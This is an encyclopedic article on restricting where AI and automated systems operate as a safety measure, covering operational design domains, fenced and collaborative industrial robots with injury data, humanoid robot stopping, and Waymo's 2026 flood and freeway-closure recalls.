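# Restricting the environment an AI system operates in as a safety measure

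## What it means to restrict an AI system's environment

Engineers who want to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer can change the system itself, or they can limit where and under what conditions it runs. The second approach is older than AI. Factory owners put fences around robots, and railway companies run driverless trains on sealed tracks. AI developers now do something similar when they test a model on computers without internet access. Each of these restrictions narrows the range of situations the system can encounter. Developers then have fewer situations to test and can rely more on the results, as long as the restriction holds.

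A system's operating limits are the stated conditions under which it may run. These can cover temperature, place, time, sensor inputs, network reach and who can physically access the system. A robot lawnmower that steers by camera can illustrate all six.

| Condition | The limit | Refusing to run | Changing the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | No children on the lawn during mowing | The blades stop when a sensor detects a child | A locked gate keeps children off the lawn |
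| Temperature | The battery charges only above freezing | The charger switches off in the cold | The owner moves the charger indoors |
| Network reach | Commands come only from the home network | The mower ignores all other senders | The router blocks all other traffic |
| Sensor inputs | The camera has a clear view | The mower stops when mud covers the lens | The owner wipes the lens before each run |
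| Place | The mower stays on one lawn | It stops when its satellite position is off the lawn | A hedge surrounds the lawn |
| Time | Mowing happens in daylight | The mower stays in its dock after sunset | The owner floodlights the lawn |

The floodlight in the last row shows that the mower needs light, and that the time of day is only a proxy for it. "Enough light for the camera" therefore states the limit better than "daytime".

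The two right-hand columns show different methods. A machine that won't run outside its permitted conditions must detect when a condition has failed, and it does no work while it is stopped. Changing the surroundings requires no detection, since the hedge stops the mower even when the software has lost track of its position. But somebody has to control the surroundings, and while a homeowner can plant a hedge, a taxi company cannot keep rain off a city's streets. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives driverless subway trains and robots in safety cages as examples of how tightly restricted surroundings allow a high degree of automation with existing technology. In very open surroundings, the institute generally expects lower degrees of automation, such as driving that a human monitors.

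Refusal has another weakness when the detector is an AI model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, warns that AI models cannot robustly detect inputs unlike their training data. A thermometer wired to the power switch does not have this problem, but it measures only temperature.

### From a written limit to a safe stop

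Using operating limits takes five steps: state the limits, test the system inside them, enforce them, detect when the system has left them, and move it to a safe condition. Hawkins describes much the same sequence for self-driving vehicles in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York.

To state the limits, developers usually start with what the system does badly. Hawkins distinguishes weaknesses in understanding the surroundings from weaknesses in acting on them. For a vehicle, the description should include lighting, because bright sunlight at a slanting angle can spoil a camera image, and road surface, because water or ice lengthens the stopping distance. The level of detail is a matter of judgement. A research group at the University of Waterloo divides atmospheric conditions alone into temperature, visibility, wind, clouds, precipitation and other things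 that obscure the view, and then describes each in detail. Hawkins cautions that such descriptions can grow too large to handle, and suggests starting with a coarse list and adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle.

The developers then test the vehicle. If they cannot show that it is safe enough within the limits, Hawkins proposes tightening the limits further. The developers may have to remove conditions such as night driving or a difficult junction from the list until they can show that the vehicle is safe enough in those that remain.

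Enforcement is whatever makes a limit hold in practice. It may be a fence, an interlock (a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a gate), a software check, a network block or a rule for people to follow. Some of these are much weaker than others. A rule in a manual, for example, works only while people read it, remember it and have no pressing reason to ignore it.

Enforcement can fail, and some conditions are outside anyone's control, so the system or its operator also needs a way to detect when it has left its limits. A system leaves its limits when it runs, knowingly or not, under conditions outside them. For example, a car restricted to clear weather in a permitted area leaves its limits if it drives out of that area, or if fog settles while it is still inside.

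In the last step, the system moves to its fallback state, the safe condition for when it reaches or leaves its limits. For a car, this might mean being parked. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a reference document from the engineering association SAE International, better known as J3016, calls this the "minimal risk condition". It treats driving and falling back as separate abilities because a system may have one without the other. On its scale from 0 to 5, a level 3 system can do all the driving in its permitted conditions but may have to ask a person to take over when those conditions end, so safety at that point depends partly on whether the person is awake and ready. Some level 3 systems could pull over by themselves, but only if the road has a clear shoulder. A level 4 system reaches the minimal risk condition without human help.

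### The operational design domain

The usual name for operating limits also comes from automated driving. J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, reproduces this wording and adds a note that these conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

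The definition applies the limits to one system or feature, so a single car can have several operational design domains (ODDs). An ODD includes only the conditions the designers intended the system to handle. If nobody designed it for snow, snow is outside its ODD, even if the car happens to cope with it. The international standards vocabulary's entry on the term gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work.

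An operational design domain (ODD) can be defined for systems other than cars. Fraunhofer generalises the definition by replacing "driving automation system" with "AI system" and adding the relevant entities around the system, such as people or other machines. For a mobile warehouse robot, one condition might be that no people are in the work area. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the term to AI components in aircraft. Under its guidance, applicants are asked to define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole aircraft.

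The most ambitious extension is that of Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf's subject is general models such as GPT-3 and Claude, which people can put to almost any use. That openness, she argues, makes their safety intractable to evaluate, because each use brings its own risks. She compares the situation with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and nobody attempts to certify a generic vehicle for every purpose. An assessor should therefore pick an application and describe its conditions under five headings:

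- the application or domain, such as health, law or finance
- the users and other people involved, including those who label data or supervise the system
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system or interface through which a harm can arise
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability
- the assets at stake, such as data, computing equipment or money

The assessor then checks the combinations for hazards. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images do not properly represent darker skin. The entry lists human health as the domain, the end user as the person concerned, training data as the vector, race as the protected characteristic and a missed cancer as the possible effect. The assessor rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, proposes a remedy, then rates the hazard again. Khlaaf concedes that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate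 those likelihoods for machine-learning models.

Khlaaf's list is broader than an ODD for a car and harder to enforce. A car can measure rain and its own position as it drives, but no sensor detects when a chatbot's user has moved from a marketing question to a medical one. Her headings are useful for finding hazards, but before they can be enforced, someone has to turn them into conditions that a machine or a person can check.

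A related difficulty arises in making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that safety cases have traditionally relied on well-specified boundaries and stable designs. Operating limits can supply some of the boundaries, but they don't keep the design stable. Many applications, Lee and colleagues note, run on a model that another company may update without notice, so the system can change while its environment stays the same.

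### Deriving limits from data

Experts usually write the ODD by hand, early in a project. This works when they understand the system's surroundings well, but less well when the conditions interact. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD's limits from records of conditions that count as inside it.

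Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension per condition, such as altitude, climb rate or time. A convex hull, which is like a skin stretched around all the points, would be the simplest way to turn them into limits, but it would also enclose any holes in the data, and the conditions in a hole may be missing because they are dangerous.

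Christensen and colleagues instead place a small bell-shaped function on each point. Its value is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, they combine the values from all N points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The result, called the affinity, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the records support x. If two recorded points each contribute 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The width of each bell depends on the spacing of the data. Points in dense regions get bells wide enough to cover the gaps to their neighbours, and isolated points get narrow ones.

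If the developers also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the program shrinks the most influential bells until the affinity at every such example falls below a chosen ceiling. The program then uses records it has held back to set the affinity threshold above which a condition counts as inside. The developers choose a tolerable rate of wrongful exclusion, such as 10%, and the threshold ensures that a future record from the same source has at most that chance of falling outside.

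The researchers first tried the method on artificial shapes whose true boundaries they knew. They measured overlap with the true region, where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000 points and a fixed threshold, the method scored 0.855 on a region made of two separate discs and 0.775 on a banana-shaped one, compared with 0.488 and 0.338 for the convex hull. The two methods scored about the same on a ring. In a harder five-dimensional case with the same fixed threshold, the method wrongly accepted 86% of the test conditions outside the true region. This is a good reason to set the threshold from held-back data, as the full procedure does.

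The more realistic test concerned aircraft collision avoidance. The team used 622,110 recorded states for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend and 385,925 for one that advises turning. They compared the derived limits with the known ones on a million sample conditions for each system. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted lay inside the known limits. However, at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the known permitted conditions for the first system and 46% for the second, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted range. An operator who adopted such limits would lose much legitimate use of the system.

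In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the data from a dangerous region, where aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given examples of what to exclude.

These figures are encouraging for a method that follows the shape of its data, but the known limits in the aviation test were a simple box of ranges that an expert could have written down quickly. A more serious limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the accepted records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. They have also not tested how it performs when conditions shift after development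 or when records are mislabelled. They offer the result as one piece of evidence within a safety case.

### Why limits make behaviour easier to predict

Testing alone supports weaker claims than people tend to think. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). That chance is 5% when λ is about 3/n, so after n hours without a failure, a tester can rule out only rates above about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence.

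A thousand hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a thousand per hour, or less than one failure every 333 hours. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million per hour, a tester needs three million hours without a failure. That is about 340 years for one machine, or four months for a thousand machines running continuously. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested.

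All of this holds only for conditions like those in the test, in roughly the same mix. The National Academies give the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in such weather. Three million hours of testing in a warm climate would not reveal the fault. Operating limits help by keeping the conditions of use similar to those of the test, so an operator who does not run the system in freezing weather does not need to know how it performs there.

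Limits also sharply reduce the number of situations to test. If ten conditions matter and each can take four values, such as dry, wet, snowy and icy for the road surface, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Limiting each condition to two values leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At one hour per combination, a single machine would need about 120 years to test the larger set and six weeks to test the smaller. Real test programmes do not try every combination, because many conditions do not affect one another. But developers often cannot tell beforehand which ones interact, and a smaller set leaves fewer combinations in which the system could behave unexpectedly.

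What limits cannot do is make the hours outside them safe, and a few such hours can dominate the total risk. The following figures are invented. Let a system cause harm at a rate of one in a million per hour inside its limits and one in a thousand per hour outside. If q is the share of hours it spends outside, then:

risk per hour = (1 − q) × 0.000001 + q × 0.001

| Case | Harms inside the limits, per million hours | Harms outside the limits, per million hours | Share of risk from outside |
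|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of hours outside | 0.99 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% of hours outside | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% of hours outside, system ten times safer inside | 0.10 | 10 | 99% |

In the first case, about nine tenths of the risk comes from one hour in a hundred. Cutting those hours to one in a thousand would reduce the total from about 11 harms per million hours to 2. Making the system ten times safer inside its limits would probably be far more work and would reduce the original total by only 8%.

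The conclusion depends on the assumed gap between the two rates. If running outside the limits were only ten times as dangerous as running inside, the 1% of hours outside would account for about 9% of the risk, and improving the system would be a better use of effort. Often nobody knows the outside rate, because the developers tested the system inside the limits.

### How the method can fail

One way a restriction can fail is that developers leave a relevant condition off the list. Hawkins warns that they may never consider such a condition in their safety work, so the hazard comes as a surprise. Published lists of conditions help, but none is guaranteed to be complete. A robotaxi company might list rain and fog but leave out floodwater on the road. A car that meets a flood is then still within its written limits. Its detection system looks only for listed conditions, so every check passes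 and nothing triggers the fallback state. The remedy is to search more widely for relevant conditions before deployment and to revise the list with operating experience.

A restriction can also fail when the list is right but a limit does not hold. The fence has a gap, or a test network that engineers believe is closed has a wrong setting and a route to the internet. The test results may be sound, but they describe an environment the system is no longer in. Detection can help if it does not rely on the same equipment as the enforcement. A network monitor that uses the faulty settings to determine what counts as outside will not detect the problem. Engineers can look for this kind of failure without involving the AI system, by trying the gate themselves or by sending a message from the test network to an outside address and checking whether it arrives.

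## Industrial robots kept apart from people

The traditional factory robot works in a cell, an enclosed area that nobody may enter while the robot has power. The main restriction therefore applies to people, and four devices usually enforce it. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Where parts pass in and out, a light curtain (a row of light beams across the opening) stops the robot when anything breaks a beam. Emergency stop buttons let people stop it by hand, but someone has to notice the danger and reach a button in time, so machine safety standards treat them as a supplement to the other devices. After any stop, a person has to reset the system before the robot can move again, so that a gate swinging shut behind a worker can't restart it.

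Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, divide a safety system into detection, evaluation and reaction. In a Siemens emergency-stop design they use as a reference, an input module detects that someone has pressed the button, a safety-rated controller determines that the machine must stop, and two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power, with the second as a backup in case the first sticks.

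The detection and evaluation parts of this design have a combined rate of about 6 dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the components. It covers equipment faults but not the possibility that a worker tapes down the gate switch to save time.

### Robots controlled by learned models

This protection doesn't depend on the robot's program, because the contactors cut the power when the gate opens, whatever movement the program has commanded. This independence matters more when the robot runs on a learned model, software that derives its movements from training data. An engineer can check the path that a conventional program repeats all day, but a learned model may respond to an unfamiliar object with a movement nobody has seen before. No practical amount of testing would show that this happens less than once in 170 million hours. If the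 robot is fenced in, its developers don't need to prove such a low rate to protect bystanders, because there are none within reach. They can also update the model without repeating that part of the safety work.

The fence has to stand beyond the robot's reach and be strong enough to stop the arm and anything it throws. The safety controller has to be separate from the model so that the model can't change it. Even then, the fence protects only the people outside it, so a bad model can still wreck the product or the robot.

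Ding and colleagues keep the same separation in their test cell. Their robot carries a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but they leave the scanner out of their safety argument because nobody has established how reliable it is.

### Slowing down as a person approaches

A robot without a fence needs another way to avoid hurting people. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, listed four, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The robot can stand still while a person is in the shared area, or the person can guide it by hand. It can limit its force so that a collision does not injure anyone. Or it can slow down and stop as a person approaches, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied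 the details in 2016.

As Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain, observer systems outside the robot do the monitoring. They must keep the person at least a certain distance away from the moving robot, so that it can stop before the two meet. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines the terms of this protective separation distance, S_p:

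S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example uses invented figures. The person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then stops in 0.3 s, travelling 0.15 m as it slows.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
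| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | Allowances for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it (C), and for errors in the measured positions of the person (Z_d) and the robot (Z_r) | 0.30 m in all |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

More than half of the separation distance comes from the person's walking, and this part shrinks when the robot moves more slowly, because the robot stops sooner. If the brakes always slow the robot at the same rate, halving its speed to 0.5 m/s halves its stopping time and quarters its stopping distance, which reduces the separation distance to 0.79 m. At 0.25 m/s the separation distance is 0.61 m, about half of which is allowances. A robot that slows down can therefore keep working while a person comes closer.

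The figure of 1.6 m/s is the worst-case walking speed in another standard, ISO 13855. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 s that the robot needs to react and stop, and would reach it while it was still moving. The calculation therefore depends on nobody approaching faster than 1.6 m/s, and often only a rule against running enforces this operating limit.

Designers can also pick a lower speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small. With the paper's reaction and stopping times, this made the distance 18 cm shorter than 1.6 m/s would have.

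Most everyday problems come from robots stopping too often. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary halts to conservative assumptions in the standard method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in two working factory cells. In each, a laser scanner monitors an inner zone, where a person's presence stops the robot, and an outer zone, where it slows the robot down. A larger inner zone lets the robot move faster and still stop in time, but people walking past stop it more often.

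The best zone size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is built. Bajrami and colleagues therefore mounted a camera in each cell for several shifts. A learned model tracked people's positions and distinguished those working at the cell from those passing by. A program then replayed the recorded movements against each permitted zone size, counted the stops each would have caused, and selected the size that lost the least working time. For one cell, the result was a safety distance of 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. That is a small sample, and confidentiality agreements prevent the researchers from publishing the full data.

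The camera has no connection to the robot's controls. A safety engineer reviews its recommendation, and the laser scanner stops the robot, so a mistake by the learned model can worsen the recommendation without weakening the existing protection. The two companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell otherwise.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

The new edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, which had been supplementary guidance. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that collaboration is now a property of the whole application, which includes the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the robot. The change makes sense because an arm that moves gently enough to bump into somebody safely can injure them if it is holding a blade.

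Where a robot relies on limited force, the companies that install it must now measure the forces and pressures of a collision. An annex lists limits for 29 regions of the body. The edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms that weigh at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kg) and move at no more than 250 mm/s. The safety functions of these robots can meet a lower reliability standard than those of larger ones.

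Cybersecurity requirements appear for the first time. Manufacturers and installers have to assess whether someone could interfere with the robot over a network, and they must also protect its safety settings against unauthorised changes. Fenceless cells need this protection more than fenced ones because their separation distance is stored in a computer rather than fixed by a steel fence, so an intruder on the factory network could change it.

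### Deaths and injuries

The longest record of deaths comes from the United States. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the short descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths, of which 34 involved stationary robots. In 32 of the 41, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim.

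At least 24 of the 41 people (59%) died while somebody was maintaining the robot. Layne treats this as a lower bound because many early descriptions left out what the victim was doing. In the second half of the period, when the descriptions were fuller, the share was 16 of 22 (73%). Where the record gives the type of work, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning sensors or looking for faults.

People enter a cell on purpose for these jobs, and experience does not always protect them. In 1984 a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience against a safety pole. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) report in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* that many people considered him among the best at working with the plant's two robots. Layne describes what appears to be the same accident and adds that the victim had entered the cell without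 shutting off the power. In another case, a machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools.

Lockout is meant to protect workers during maintenance. The worker switches off the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. Layne recommends both lockout and guarding the cell. But lockout depends on workers following the rule, and a worker who expects to clear a jam in ten seconds has a reason to skip it.

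The data are consistent with fences working and only maintenance remaining dangerous, but they cannot establish this. Only ten of the descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, and Layne does not say how many robots were in use or how many hours people spent maintaining them. Deaths stayed at about the same level while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests that the risk per robot fell. The total number of deaths is also uncertain. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who works at NIOSH, does not explain why his count differs, though he believes his search missed some cases.

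Injury records are larger but no more useful for comparing fenced and unfenced robots. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims. They classed 150 as involving caged robots and 336 uncaged ones, but could not tell for the other 590. Even if they had classified every claim, the counts would not show which kind was safer unless we also knew how many robots of each kind Ohio's factories had.

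Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but robot technology also improved, and their data cannot separate the two. The robot had no power in at least 202 of the claims, and a stop circuit cannot prevent a strained back or a fall from a machine that is already off. Falls, slips and trips accounted for 11% of the claims but 30% of the cost.

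Mobile robots cause different injuries from stationary ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), a study by Sanders and colleagues of severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator, counted 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots mostly caused fractures to the legs and feet.

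### The argument over fences

Companies that want to remove fences usually want people and robots to share a task. A robot can hold or carry a part all day while a person does the fiddly work that is hard to automate. This appeals especially to smaller firms, which may have many jobs that a robot can do only in part. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. These companies sell robot systems, so they have an interest in looser rules, but they also see first-hand the time lost to the standards.

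Fenceless cells save space when the robot is slow or people cross only now and then, but a fast robot can need more clear floor without a fence than with one. Suppose a robot can reach 1 m in every direction. A fence just beyond its reach encloses about 3 square metres. Without the fence, and with the separation distance of 1.19 m from the example above, people would have to stay out of about 15 square metres for the robot to work at full speed with its arm extended. They may cross that area, unlike a fenced one, but each crossing slows the robot down.

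Safety specialists reply that removing the fence makes protection depend on more things. Sensors have to detect every person, reaction and stopping times have to stay as short as calculated, and people have to move as the designers assumed. Contact between people and robots also becomes routine. When NIOSH set up a centre for robotics research in 2017, John Howard, then the director of NIOSH, said that such robots present a "risk profile that is not yet well understood", EHS Today reported. This still seems true, judging by the Ohio figures.

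The case for a fence is strongest for robots that are fast, heavy or run on learned models, because a fence requires the fewest assumptions about what the robot will do. For a small, slow arm with a harmless tool, a fence may cost more than it is worth. Factories with an approved layout often keep it anyway. Bajrami and colleagues found no customers beyond their two test companies, and even those were reluctant to change a safety design that had passed inspection, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

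### Humanoid robots

Cutting the power is a good fallback for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid robot falls over when it loses power. Ding and colleagues studied the safety implications in a test cell where a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, picked up a one-inch cube and put it down at two stations along a conveyor. The cell measured about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the one open side.

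If a person or the robot breaks a beam, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless link. The robot must then stop and keep its balance. It does the same if the link fails, and it must not move again until someone resets the system.

Ding and colleagues could assess the light curtain and the controller with established methods, but not the last stage, the robot's stop. This is because the robot has to use its own balancing software to stop safely, and it may receive the command mid-stride with one foot off the ground. Nobody has certified that software as a safety device, and no dedicated standard exists for doing so. Other researchers have trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene before it no longer can. Ding and colleagues point out that this gives only a probability, while certification requires a guarantee.

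The humanoid thus loses the main advantage of the fenced cell, which is that safety does not depend on the robot's program. A closed fence could restore this advantage if it stood farther away than the robot could fall. The safety system could then cut the power without endangering anyone, although falls would sometimes damage the robot. The closed fence would also remove the open side through which operators reach the work.

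## Robotaxis limited by place, road and weather

A taxi company limits which roads its driverless cars use and in what weather, because it cannot fence off a city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than half a million trips a week in the United States with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2026 some of its cars drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo responded by narrowing the conditions in which its fleet could run. Companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, so Waymo's filings give dates for many of these changes.

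### How developers write the limits

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is the international standard for writing an operational design domain (ODD). It sorts conditions into three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples that mattered for Waymo in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions, signs and zones | Freeways, ramp-closure signs, roads that flood |
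| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connections | Storms that can cause flash floods |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the car itself | Police cars holding back traffic |

A broad description can allow more than the developers intended. Under the standard, including a general condition also includes every specific condition within it, so "rain" covers both a drizzle and a cloudburst. If a car can handle only light rain, the developers have to specify a limit, such as less than 2.5 mm per hour. Likewise, a service area drawn around a city includes everything inside it unless the developers exclude something, such as an underpass that floods every spring.

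Limits can also depend on one another. In one of the standard's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Another example allows heavy rain for up to two minutes, so that a short burst doesn't end the trip.

Under ISO's standard, the car has to detect an approaching limit early enough to respond. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it must either move to its fallback state or continue with reduced capability, such as a lower speed. The standard also calls for tests inside the limits, across the boundary and outside the limits, including a check that the system does not start outside them. It does not cover how to monitor each condition.

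### How Waymo enforces them

In its filings, Waymo calls its operating limits the "approved scope of operation". The company enforces them partly through the maps its cars use. If Waymo marks a road as closed to the fleet, the route planner avoids it, so the car can stay off the road without having to recognise anything there.

Weather controls restrict the fleet at times and in places where the risk of flooding is high. They take effect before any car has met water, so their effectiveness depends on the quality of the information about where water will collect. Waymo can update the maps and weather controls for the whole fleet at once, and its remote-assistance staff can help a car in difficulty.

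A robotaxi's last resort is to stop. A stopped car does little harm on a quiet street, but one that stops in a freeway traffic lane may be hit from behind. Even where stopping is safe for one car, many cars stopping at once can block a city's streets. Waymo cars shut down in San Francisco during a power outage, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Disabled Waymos were also probably partly to blame for heavy congestion in the city on 4 July, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), and the mayor asked state regulators for rules on robotaxis at large events and in emergencies.

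### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

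The car's software detected the flood water but responded wrongly, so better detection alone would not have helped. Waymo's limits had also allowed the car onto that road in that weather.

Waymo narrowed its limits the same day, using the weather controls and the maps to keep cars off higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. "Recall" here is a legal term for a safety defect and its remedy, and no car had to go to a garage. NHTSA lists the narrower limits as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

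The company also suspended its San Antonio service while it reviewed how it monitored floods. Electrek (2026) reported in May that the service was about to resume.

The interim limits had been in force for a month when flash floods hit Atlanta on 20 May. One Waymo had to be recovered and water held up a handful of others, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Either the limits did not cover the streets in question or the weather controls failed to predict the flooding. The limits applied to higher-speed roads, so they would not have covered a slower street. Fox Business does not report what kind of road the cars were on or whether they recognised the water.

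Waymo then paused all service in Atlanta. In May it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because of flooded streets, according to CBS News. A citywide pause disrupts far more service than closing selected roads, but it doesn't require predicting which streets will flood.

### Closed freeway lanes in April and May

Waymo opened freeways to its riders only in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). Freeways have no pedestrians or junctions, but traffic moves faster, and a lane that was open in the morning may have a road crew in it by night.

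According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The cars failed to recognise the signs. The limits on where the cars could drive were also at fault, because the closures were planned in advance and Waymo could have taken those ramps off its maps. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

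On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area left the open freeway lane and drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. With the second fault, a car might have detected the cones correctly and still driven between them.

Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that month when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up. Police chased the car before it left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

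On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and fix the causes. On 8 June it decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The remedy changed both the system and its operating limits. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and extended what remote staff can do once a car has entered a construction zone.

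### The return to freeways and the November ban

According to NHTSA, Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway service for riders restarted on 29 July, in Phoenix. In the month between, the cars presumably drove on freeways without paying passengers. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami were to follow, and a spokesperson expected service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days, according to SFist.

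The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the first eight, the cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

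The three entries on 9 November are the most informative because they happened after Waymo had narrowed its limits on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes. The new limits did not keep the cars away from a coned-off construction zone, and the cars' software did not stop them from driving into it. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

In a separate incident that month on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic so a crew could clear debris. Officers had to block it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The car behaved wrongly, whether or not its software understood what the patrol cars were doing. No map could have shown the hold in advance, since police can start one within minutes.

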